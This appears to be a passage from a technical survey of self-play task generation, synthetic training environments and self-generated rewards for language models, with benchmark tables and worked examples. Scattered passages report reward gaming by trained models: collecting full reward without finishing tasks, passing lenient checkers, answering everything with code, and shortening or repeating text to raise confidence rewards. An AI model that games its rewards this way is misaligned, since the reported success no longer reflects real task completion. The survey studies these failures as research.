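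A solver that reaches the final state gets a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward is the fraction of checkpoints it reached, so failed attempts at hard tasks can still provide a training signal. Suppose all eight attempts at a task with three checkpoints fail, but two reach the first checkpoint. If only full success were rewarded, every advantage would be zero. With partial rewards, two attempts get ⅓ and six get 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two attempts had solved the task and the other six had got 0.

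The formula has a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An attempt that reaches every checkpoint and then fails gets the same reward as a success. The plate task has only one checkpoint, so an agent that cooled the plate and never put it back would get the full reward.

The proposer's reward for difficulty follows R-Zero's curve, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and is at most 1. The proposer also earns 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each kind of action, and these bonuses can outweigh the reward for difficulty. A valid task with three distinct subtasks earns at least 0.9 even if the solver never completes it, though the checkpoints may still make such a task useful.

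Liu and colleagues tested the result on ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments in text, and on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. They used a model with 4 billion weights for the first two and one with 30 billion for the AppWorld scores below. The numbers are percentages of the benchmarks' own test tasks:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
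|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Human-written tasks still gave better results in all three, by 10.6, 6.7 and 3.0 points. The self-written tasks produced 84% to 92% of the improvement that the human-written tasks did. The AppWorld gap is about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations of the same agent. Training on both kinds of task gave the best results, but the combined run included 200 steps of self-play before its training on human tasks, so some of the extra gain may come from longer training.

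Training worked much better when the proposer acted in the environment before writing tasks. Liu and colleagues tried a proposer that wrote tasks from only a description of the environment, with the solver's most common final state as the test of success. On ScienceWorld this version scored 4.8%, less than the untrained model. A proposer that acted first scored 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised this to the 42.9% in the table. On AppWorld the same steps gave 29.5%, 45.8% and 59.7%. The second step changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

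Explorer-Zero replaces only the list of tasks and their tests. Human developers still supply the applications, the simulated people whose accounts the agent uses, and the rule for comparing states. Their contribution is considerable, since AppWorld reports five months of human effort on its data.

### How task writing fails

Generated tasks help only while they stay diverse, solvable and relevant, as Yang and colleagues put it. Tasks can fail to meet any of these conditions, and fixing one failure sometimes makes another worse.

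A weak model can write mostly invalid problems. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B for an instruction and a checking function, the function was runnable Python in only 47.7% of cases. 9.5% of proposals also included an example solution that passed, and 5.2% passed the full filter, which included the failure cases. At that rate, 800 usable tasks require about 15,000 proposals.

One author read 50 attempts under each version of the filter. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also let through more checking functions that were too lenient, some of which passed an agent that had done nothing. A function that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution. Adding the failure cases removed every wrongly rewarded attempt from the sample. Many attempts still failed through no fault of the solver, mostly because the instruction left something out.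 For instance, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order. Code can check that a solution exists, but this doesn't show that a solver could find it from the instruction.

Explorer-Zero's proposals improved with training, with the share that passed its filter rising from about 45% to about 80%. But the filter is light. It checks that the proposer submitted a task, that no subtasks repeat, and that the applications and objects named in the task appeared in the exploration.

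Wrong answers are a greater danger in R-Zero, where the solver's majority answer is treated as correct. The proposer earns the full reward when five of the solver's ten answers agree, whether the question is hard or merely ambiguous. Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of ten answers match the majority, noting that very low agreement often indicates an ill-posed question. Removing this filter lowered the average score on mathematics from 49.1 to 47.4 and on general reasoning from 31.2 to 26.7.

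But the filter also discards the questions with the highest agreement, whose answers are the most trustworthy. Suppose that on each question the solver gives the right answer with some fixed probability and otherwise always makes the same mistake. At 80%, about 94% of the questions that pass the filter have the right answer attached, but at 60% only about 69% do. So as a proposer learns to write harder questions, more of the attached answers tend to be wrong, and the solver trains on those errors.

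R-Zero's scores eventually fell in every model that Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-weight model improved for three rounds before declining sharply. A growing share of wrong labels would produce this pattern, but the scores alone don't rule out a narrowing range of questions as the cause.

Developers have tried harder to prevent repetition than any other failure. R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by similar wording and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. If a quarter of the batch uses one template, each of those questions loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a larger drop than removing the filter caused. The penalty catches questions that reuse a template with new numbers, but it can miss differently worded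 questions that need the same method. Absolute Zero instead shows the proposer earlier triplets and asks for something different. With a fixed prompt, its average mathematics score fell from 38.4 to 33.1.

Tasks need to be varied because practice on a few doesn't carry over to others. Zhou and colleagues found that more attempts at the same 200 tasks raised success on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the test. Test scores rose steadily only with 800 tasks. Their strict filter also made the 8-billion-parameter model's tasks more similar in length. It didn't have this effect on tasks from a 70-billion-parameter model, whose proposals were better to begin with.

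Explorer-Zero's proposer wrote a narrower range of tasks as training went on, even though it receives a bonus for different kinds of action. The share of its AppWorld tasks that involved more than one application fell from 27% to 18%. Its tasks also became deeper, with more steps that depended on one another. Liu and colleagues found that a proposer without the subtask bonus narrowed faster.

Trivial tasks are easier to discourage, because in both Absolute Zero and R-Zero the proposer earns nothing for a task the solver always completes. But any added bonus can bring them back in another form. In one Explorer-Zero run, the proposer declared logging in to a music service as a subtask, although it had been instructed not to count such preparation, and the filter didn't reject it. Such padding doesn't seem to have become dominant. Liu and colleagues traced which steps contributed to the final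 task, and found that a larger share did so with the subtask bonus than without it.

Language Self-Play failed in the opposite way. After 500 rounds, its proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. In some runs the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to respond to most requests with Python code, whether or not code was useful. Training already included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, meant to discourage meaningless queries.

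Kuba and colleagues addressed this by adding a second score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the response addresses it, and the system adds this rating to both players' rewards. Writing nonsense then lowers the proposer's reward, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers say that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they report scores from two fairly short comparisons.

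Both comparisons used Llama-3.2 3B and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original's, as judged by GPT-4o. Two identical models would each win a third of the time, because ties count separately. Starting from the original model, self-play reached a win rate of 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, compared with 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on a human-prepared set of instructions. Starting from the model already trained that way, self-play lowered the win rate from 40.9% to 40.0% without the quality score and raised it to 43.1% with it. Most of the improvement was on open-ended conversational questions, which resemble the ones the proposer writes, and performance on typical chatbot requests got worse.

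## Can a model build the environments it trains in?

The proposers described so far wrote tasks for environments that people had built. Early systems that also generated the environment used no language model and changed only the terrain of a simulated world.

### Terrains and walkers that evolve together

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses that the same algorithm generated. POET keeps a population of pairs, each with a terrain and a small neural network that controls a walker on it. It starts with flat ground and a network with random weights. A few numbers describe each terrain's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness. To make a new terrain, the algorithm randomly changes some of these numbers in a terrain whose walker already does well. It adds the new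 terrain only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as success, and it gives priority to terrains unlike the existing ones. R-Zero's filter works on a similar principle.

The algorithm also tests walkers on one another's terrains and copies a walker to any terrain where it beats the one already there. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. Its copy on a terrain with stumps kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The algorithm then copied this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one. Without such transfers, POET solved no terrains in the hardest class. Training new walkers directly on terrains that POET had produced and solved also failed. On each of five such terrains, the best of five attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6.

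People designed most of this world. They wrote the physics simulator, fixed the walker's body and set a maximum for every obstacle, so the difficulty could eventually "max out", as Wang, Lehman and colleagues put it. They also wrote a single reward formula, which gives points for forward movement and subtracts 100 for a fall. The formula applies to any terrain, so the walker can be scored on every new one, much as the rules of chess determine the result of any game AlphaZero plays.

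*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed list of obstacles with a second small network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes to this network produce shapes that nobody listed in advance. The algorithm could no longer measure novelty by comparing stump heights, so it treats a terrain as new to the extent that different walkers do well on it. It ranks all the walkers by their scores on a terrain, spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and measures the distance between the ranks for two terrains. If five walkers rank in the same order on a new terrain as on an old one, the distance is 0. If the order is reversed, the distance is √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.58.

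The researchers counted the new terrains that each version both produced and solved. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, because its list of obstacles allowed only limited variation. The enhanced version's count was still rising at 60,000 rounds. The researchers expect it to level off eventually too, because this walker could physically cross only a limited number of obstacle courses.

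### Problems written as programs

A program can describe far more than the shape of the ground, but a new kind of problem also needs its own scoring rule. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, present EvoEnv, a system from the Chinese company Tencent in which one model writes both. Each of its environments is a short Python program with three parts. A generator G takes a random number σ and a difficulty setting δ, and produces the details of a problem, z, and a reference answer, a. A renderer Π turns the details into a written prompt, x. A scorer S then judges the solver's response, y:

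(z, a) = G(σ, δ)

x = Π(z)

reward = S(y, z, a)

One of the paper's examples is the subset-sum problem, in which the solver picks numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. The generator works backwards from a solution. At difficulty 0, the list has eight numbers between 1 and 50. Suppose the generator first picks 8, 17 and 29, which gives a target of 54. It then adds five random numbers, 5, 12, 20, 33 and 41, and shuffles the list. The renderer turns the list and target into a prompt to find numbers in [33, 8, 20, 17, 5, 41, 29, 12] that add up to 54.

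The scorer adds up the solver's numbers and checks that the list contains each number at least as many times as the answer uses it. An answer of 5, 8 and 41 adds up to the target of 54 and earns 1, even though the generator had planted a different solution. An answer of 17, 17 and 20 also adds up to 54 but earns 0, because the list contains only one 17.

Absolute Zero's proposer writes one program and one input for each deduction task. An EvoEnv program can produce any number of problems, so the system can check the program once and reuse it. But the solver still gives a single answer to each problem, and the program only scores it. In this report's terms, the model has written a reusable family of tasks with a verifier, which still runs in a Python interpreter that people supplied.

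### Solve-verify asymmetry

The method relies on what Shi and colleagues call stable solve-verify asymmetry, meaning that a model can often write code that computes or checks an answer more reliably than it can find the answer by reasoning. For some problems, a known method is short to write but tedious to carry out. For example, a model can easily write a call to Python's sorting function but may make mistakes sorting a long list token by token. Other problems may take a long search to solve but are quick to check. In subset-sum, the task is to select numbers from a list that add up to a target, so checking an answer takes only a few additions. But there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible selections from eight numbers, and about 16.8 million from 24.

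The problem doesn't become as much harder as the second figure implies. The example program keeps every number between 1 and 50, so 24 of them can't add up to more than 1,200. On average, at least 13,000 selections share each possible total, and the solver needs to find only one that adds up to the target. A higher difficulty setting can therefore make a problem longer without making it much harder, which is a good reason to measure difficulty by the solver's results.

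Shi and colleagues argue that the policy can't close the gap by gaming the verifier, because the verifier is frozen code. This holds only if the code is correct, and the gap can close in other ways. A policy that improves enough will sort long lists without mistakes. A policy with access to Python could run the sorting function, so this kind of gap requires a solver that reasons without tools. Shi and colleagues also limit their claim to problems that a compact program can generate and check, which leaves out open-ended judgement.

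### How a program gets into training

The model in training writes candidate programs after seeing a few examples. Each candidate then has to pass five levels of mechanical checks, which people designed:

| Level | What the program must do | A fault this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contain valid Python with the expected parts | There is no scorer |
| 2 | Run from start to finish at several difficulty settings | The generator crashes on short lists |
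| 3 | Give the same problem again for the same random number | The answer changes between runs |
| 4 | Give different problems for different random numbers and settings | Every list is the same |
| 5 | Accept its own reference answer and reject altered or malformed ones | The scorer accepts any list |

A program can pass all five checks even if its code doesn't match the problem it describes. For example, the description might ask for the best possible route while the code computes only a fairly good one. The model in training therefore reviews each remaining program three times, with the code, sample problems and reference answers in its prompt, and a single rejection excludes the program.

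Shi and colleagues tested this rule on 79 programs that had passed all five levels in earlier runs. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, judged 35 of them faulty, and the comparison treats its judgments as correct. A single review by the 4-billion-parameter model caught only 12 of those. Three reviews, where any one rejection was enough to fail a program, caught 30 faulty programs, missed four and wrongly rejected five sound ones. (These counts add up to 34 faulty programs, one fewer than the paper gives elsewhere.) About 9% of the programs that passed the triple review would be faulty, compared with 37% after a single review. The smaller model had the most trouble with parts that didn't fit together, such as a value in the generator that never reached the prompt.

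The reviewer's verdicts don't affect the reward for writing programs, so training doesn't directly teach the model to write whatever its own review accepts. But the author, the reviewer and the solver share the same weights, so every update changes all three. Training can therefore change which programs are admitted, even though the scorer of an admitted program is independent of the policy.

To measure difficulty, the system has the solver answer up to eight problems from the program, once each. It rejects the program if every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The author's reward for difficulty is highest at a success rate of 0.3, close to the one in four at which Absolute Zero's reward peaks:

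reward for difficulty = exp(−(success rate − 0.3)² ÷ 2w²)

Here w sets how quickly the reward falls on either side of the target. Shi and colleagues chose a target below one half because problems that the solver gets right half the time can soon become too easy. Each answer is to a different problem, so the success rate doesn't show how hard any single problem is. A program that produced two trivial problems for every six impossible ones would have a success rate of 0.25, but GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same problem, and neither kind would produce any.

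To measure novelty, a separate frozen model compares the program's prompt and code with those of earlier programs. The similarity score is the average of the closest prompt match and the closest code match, so old code with a new prompt counts as a partial repeat. A score of 0.8 or more excludes the program. The author also receives a bonus of (1 − similarity) times a weight, which rises from 2 to 5 as new programs become more alike.

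Under this formula, the bonus can outweigh correctness. At the highest weight, a program that runs but fails level 3, with a similarity of 0.5, gets a reward of −0.25 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.25. A sound program of ideal difficulty with a similarity of 0.78 gets 1 + 5 × 0.22 = 2.1. The faulty program stays out of the pool, but if both programs were in the same group, the update would favour the faulty one.

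The system retires a program from the pool after five rounds of use and may then show it to the model as an example when asking for new ones. The pool starts with ten programs that people chose. Whether these count as outside input is a separate question. The system doesn't retire one of the ten if that would reduce their share of the active pool below a fifth. Subset-sum is one of the ten, so the example above shows the format but not the model's ability to invent programs.

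### What EvoEnv gained

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps each. In the run they describe in most detail, the system admitted 840 programs. The settings imply about 12,800 proposals, so roughly one in fifteen got in. The researchers compared EvoEnv with R-Zero, with training on DAPO's 17,000 collected mathematics problems, and with RLVE, a method that trains on environments written by people. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and programming:

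| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| DAPO's problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RLVE | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Every other method lowered the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already strong. R-Zero keeps producing new questions but treats the solver's vote as the correct answer, while RLVE computes its answers in code but trains on a fixed set of environments. The results fit the researchers' view that a strong model needs both new problems and a reward that doesn't depend on its own answers to improve.

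They don't establish it, however. Exhausted tasks give GRPO no signal, so they alone can't explain why training on DAPO's problems lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score by 7.6 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that continued training on a poorly matched set can narrow a model's behaviour or make it forget, but the comparison's settings may also have contributed. The comparison also leaves out Absolute Zero, which scores single tasks by running code. Including it would have more directly tested the main claim that reusable environments are better than individual problems.

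The 2.4-point gain is uneven across benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rose by 5.0 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 4.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but both figures come from single runs. Its score on AIME 2025, averaged over 16 runs, rose by 4.2 points, while its score on AIME 2024 fell by 0.5.

Both parts of the author model's reward seem to matter. On the seven tests in this comparison, the full system again gained 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 without the reward for validity and difficulty and 0.6 without the novelty bonus. During training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on the training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the new programs became harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments written by people rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. A model that trained on a fixed set of environments stayed near 72%.

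### Applications built from code and databases

An agent that manages orders or books flights needs an environment that changes with each action. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 such environments with a pipeline called Agent World Model. GPT-5 wrote them, starting from the names of 100 popular websites.

For an online shop, the model might first write ten customer requests, including a refund for a duplicate order. It then designs a database for the orders and refunds, fills it with invented records, and writes functions that let an agent read and change them. Finally, it writes a check for each request that compares the database before and after the agent's work. If the code crashes, the pipeline sends the error message to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. The applications average 35 functions and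 nearly 2,000 lines of code, and cost about 57 dollars per hundred to generate.

GPT-5 also grades the agents. It reads the record of an agent's actions and the result of the database check, then gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Wang, Xu and colleagues didn't rely on the check alone because faults in the applications could make its result wrong. On BFCLv3, a test of function calling, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 after training with the database check alone, 55.5 with GPT-5's judgement alone and 65.9 with both.

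The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the applications. They also trained each model in a second way, using the same tasks and functions but letting GPT-5 predict what each function would return instead of running the code. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-weight model, including τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools:

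| Source of the responses in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5's predictions | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5's code | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Running the code gave better overall scores than prediction on all three tests and at all three model sizes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83 of 100 sampled applications, and GPT-5.1 found them in 74. When the researchers inspected bugs themselves, the most common kind was a failure to handle unusual inputs. The two models estimated that bugs made between 11.5% and 14% of tasks impossible. The three Qwen3 models never solved 24% to 28% of their training tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks were hard, but the bug counts suggest that some of them had no solution.

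This pipeline is a form of distillation, because a stronger model teaches weaker ones. GPT-5's knowledge of how shops and banks work determines what the Qwen3 models practise, and its judgement determines their reward, although they don't copy its answers as they would in ordinary distillation. The results show that a strong model can build useful environments for a weaker one. The smaller models probably couldn't have built them for themselves. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model many times larger than any of the three Qwen3 models, all 100 applications it built had bugs.

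*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from real software documentation instead of website names. A search agent searches online for descriptions of existing tools, a coding agent writes a matching database and functions, and a testing agent runs them and reports errors until the tests pass. The pipeline produced 85 environments with 842 functions. Its tests can still miss mistakes, for example if the coding and testing agents misread the documentation in the same way.

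EnvFactory then works out which functions depend on others. For example, booking a hotel requires an identifier that the hotel search returns, so any task that includes the booking must include the search or get the identifier from another source. The pipeline turns a sequence of function calls into a request, then removes details that an agent could infer. Other agents attempt the request several times, and the best attempt becomes the reference solution. The training reward can combine matching this solution's function calls with reaching the same final database, and weighting the two equally worked best in the researchers' tests. Matching the calls can penalize an agent that solves the task in a different but valid order, a problem Xu and colleagues reduce by ignoring details that don't affect the result.

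The paper's main text doesn't name the model behind these agents. The distillation is more direct than in Agent World Model because the trained models first learn to imitate 1,622 recorded conversations. Imitation raised Qwen3-8B's average over four benchmarks from 29.2 to 30.8, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.4. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage was less reliable. It raised Qwen3-8B's multi-turn function calling score from 41.3 to 44.4 but lowered its τ²-bench score from 32.3 to 29.1.

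Xu and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-weight model from Agent World Model. It scored 28.4 on τ²-bench, down from 32.3 before this training, although its developers, Wang, Xu and colleagues, had reported an improvement. Different test settings may partly explain the discrepancy. The model learned to work from a shortened record of its recent steps, and its developers found that giving the full record to their 4-billion-weight version cut its score from 22.6 to 9.4.

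### Predicting an environment's responses

Code has to anticipate every action an agent may take. A learned simulator avoids this by predicting the response to whatever the agent does. At the Chinese company Alibaba, the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two such models, with 35 billion and 397 billion weights. The simulator f predicts the next observation, ô, from a description of the environment, c, and all observations o and actions a so far:

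ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

The description can include special conditions, such as a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. If the agent then tries to install a large software package, the simulator should show the download finishing and the installation failing for lack of space. Other instructions make a search return only part of a result, so the agent has to take further steps to find the rest.

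The simulators learned from more than 10 million records of agents acting in real environments, including command lines, web browsers and Android systems. The Qwen Team reports that training agents in about 4,000 simulated environments improved their scores on two benchmarks, and that controlled simulation produced larger gains than training in real environments alone. Most of the agents were Qwen models of the smaller size, so the outside knowledge came more from the recorded responses of real software than from a stronger teacher model.

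In a shop built on a database, a refund changes a stored record, and later requests read that record. A learned simulator has to infer the shop's state from the text of the conversation, so it may report twenty steps later that the customer never received the refund. The comparison in Agent World Model supports this concern, but it used GPT-5 as the simulator without training it for that role, so it doesn't show how well a purpose-built simulator works.

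The Qwen Team argues that simulators allow practice where real actions would be irreversible or the software is private, and that they can produce rare conditions on demand. It does not give lower cost as its reason for using them. DeepSeek, another large Chinese developer, uses code. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 describes a pipeline that created thousands of executable environments for training agents. DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outside researchers can't count bugs in the environments as they can for Agent World Model.

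### What people still supply

None of these systems starts from nothing:

| System | What generates the environments | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced POET | Random changes to a small network | Physics, the walker's body, the reward formula and the admission rules |
| EvoEnv | The model in training | Ten starting programs, Python, nine permitted libraries and the validation rules |
| Agent World Model | GPT-5 | 100 website names, Python, database software, a standard interface for tools and the order of the steps |
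| EnvFactory | Separate search, coding and testing agents | Online documentation, Python, the interface and the test criteria |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | A trained simulator, which predicts responses | Real software to learn from and a common format for actions and responses |

MM-Zero similarly depends on existing software to turn its coder's programs into pictures. The solver can examine the pictures, but its actions don't change them.

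Every system that runs generated code also needs an operating system and a sandbox to contain the code. EvoEnv, for example, runs each check in a separate process with a 30-second limit. It also requires every problem to be reproducible and a short program to be able to check every answer. These requirements favour some subjects. Number theory appears in 68% of the environments that EvoEnv generated in its most closely studied run, and one late example combines subsets, cycles, greatest common divisors and chains of primes.

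## Can a model reward itself?

A short program can check a sum but can't judge a resignation letter, and even in mathematics somebody usually has to supply the right answers. A model that rewards its own outputs needs neither the program nor the answers. These intrinsic rewards measure either the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers.

### Confidence and agreement

At each step of an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose an answer has T tokens, πₜ is the distribution at step t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Two common confidence rewards are:

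self-certainty = (1/T) × Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

negative entropy = −(1/T) × Σₜ H(πₜ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. H, the entropy, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For one step and a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two rewards are:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
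| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

Both rise as the model puts more probability on one token, whether or not that token is right. Other confidence rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and either multiply them or average their logarithms.

Agreement rewards need several answers to the same task. TTRL, a 2025 method for training on questions without answer keys, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. R-Zero trains its solver with the same kind of vote. EMPO, also from 2025, groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the sample, so five matching answers out of eight would each get 0.625. A plain vote works for numbers but not for essays, because a program has to be able to compare the answers.

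### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24, which makes 408, and the policy gives eight answers. Five of them agree, two make a different error or get it right, and one is 418. GRPO turns the votes into these advantages:

| Answer | When the majority is right | When the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 5 answers, +0.77 each | 2 answers, −1.29 each |
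| 398 | 2 answers, −1.29 each | 5 answers, +0.77 each |
| 418 | 1 answer, −1.29 | 1 answer, −1.29 |
| Rewards that an answer key would also give | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

When the majority is right, the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key, and the update makes 408 more likely. If the majority is wrong, the update reinforces the mistake, as in the earlier comparison with a Python interpreter, and only the answer 418 gets the correct reward. The algorithm receives five ones and three zeros in both cases, so the rewards don't indicate whether the majority was right.

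### Why the rewards sharpen what is already there

He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated training on a vote makes the policy give its initial majority answer every time. They call this sharpening. Their analysis starts from a standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reward stays fixed, the best policy multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by e^(1/β) and rescales the total to 1. A majority answer with probability p therefore moves towards:

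p* = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If β is about 0.91, e^(1/β) is 3, and each complete update triples the odds of the majority answer. If that answer starts at five in eight (0.625), its probability rises to 0.833, 0.938 and then 0.978 over three updates. Each update multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by a factor that approaches one third.

Real training takes one step towards p* and then votes again, so the proof must assume that the majority answer never changes and that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to p*. The probability of all other answers then shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor per round. The theorem gives this factor as e^(−1/β), but the proof derives it only for complete updates. In the example, if each step covered a tenth of the distance, the factor would be about 0.93. In the limit, only solutions that lead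 to the initial majority answer have nonzero probability, and their probabilities relative to one another are the same as before training, so the policy has learned no new solution to that question.

The researchers checked this on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per vote. The leading answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the votes, kept its lead, and had over 98% after 50 steps.

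The proof is narrower than the claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen. For rewards based on entropy or on the probability of the answer, the paper gives only a sketch, which assumes that updates are well behaved. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because a model's next-token predictions can be very confident throughout an answer that it rarely gives. The proof also uses the current policy as the reference in every round. Many training systems instead use a fixed copy of the initial policy, which in the example above would stop the majority answer's probability from rising past 0.833. But a fixed reference makes little difference if β is very small. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is e²⁰⁰, and the penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

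Sharpening can still raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, the right answer is the most common and has a probability of one half. On the other 30, the right answer has a probability of one fifth and some wrong answer is more common. Average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 41%. After complete sharpening it is 70%, because the model always gets the first group right and the second group wrong. This gain requires no labels, and 70% is the most that this training can achieve on these questions while the most common answers stay the same.

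### The rise and the fall

The theorem predicts that accuracy on the training questions will level off, but in practice it usually falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 problems, once with majority votes and once with the stored answers. Early on, training with the votes matched or beat training with the stored answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the model kept agreeing more often with its own majority, while the votes became less accurate and the test scores fell.

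The researchers varied four training settings for five intrinsic rewards, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The model rewarded with the product of its token probabilities soon wrote answers that were too short, because each added token lowers the product. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a reward of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. The two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict and improves the average. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. In several of the appendix's runs, self-certainty stayed stable without improving much, so the paper's conclusion that every method eventually fails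 is less secure for self-certainty.

The theorem can't explain the fall by itself. If every question kept its initial majority, the votes would stay as accurate as at the start. Their accuracy fell, so some majorities must have changed, which the first assumption rules out. The four-problem check couldn't reveal this because it trained on one problem at a time, whereas in ordinary training an update for one question also changes the answers to others. This can do great damage, as another of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers collected votes on 1,024 problems once and then made 1,024 updates with the same votes. The policy's answers came to match the votes completely, and its scores on all three competitions fell to zero.

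He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the average log-probability of the answer as the reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers took six problems on which the highest reward usually went to a wrong answer and trained the model on each separately. The model then correctly answered two other problems that it had initially got wrong. But it had also gone from wrong to right on the same two in the first experiment, so it was evidently already close to solving them. The experiment doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

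### What determines when the fall comes

According to the paper's abstract, the timing of collapse depends on "model prior rather than engineering choices", where "prior" means how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness. But the paper's results show that engineering matters too. Majority voting collapsed within 20 steps when the researchers updated the weights after every example in a batch of 64, and lasted longest when they used the whole batch for one update. Updating on fewer examples at a time is worse because the votes come from an earlier version of the policy than the one being updated.

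Sampling more answers for each vote also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 answers per question, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass. A larger sample identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, but it also pushes the policy towards that answer more consistently.

Differences between models were just as large. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept over 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Larger models didn't always last longer, as Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B.

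He et al. found that training stayed stable on very small sets of problems. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on the smaller sets with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy was about half as large after training on 32 problems as after training on 512.

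The researchers suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally. A further explanation comes from GRPO, in which a question stops affecting training once all eight answers to it agree. The 32-problem run reached this agreement quickly, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which the answers still differ.

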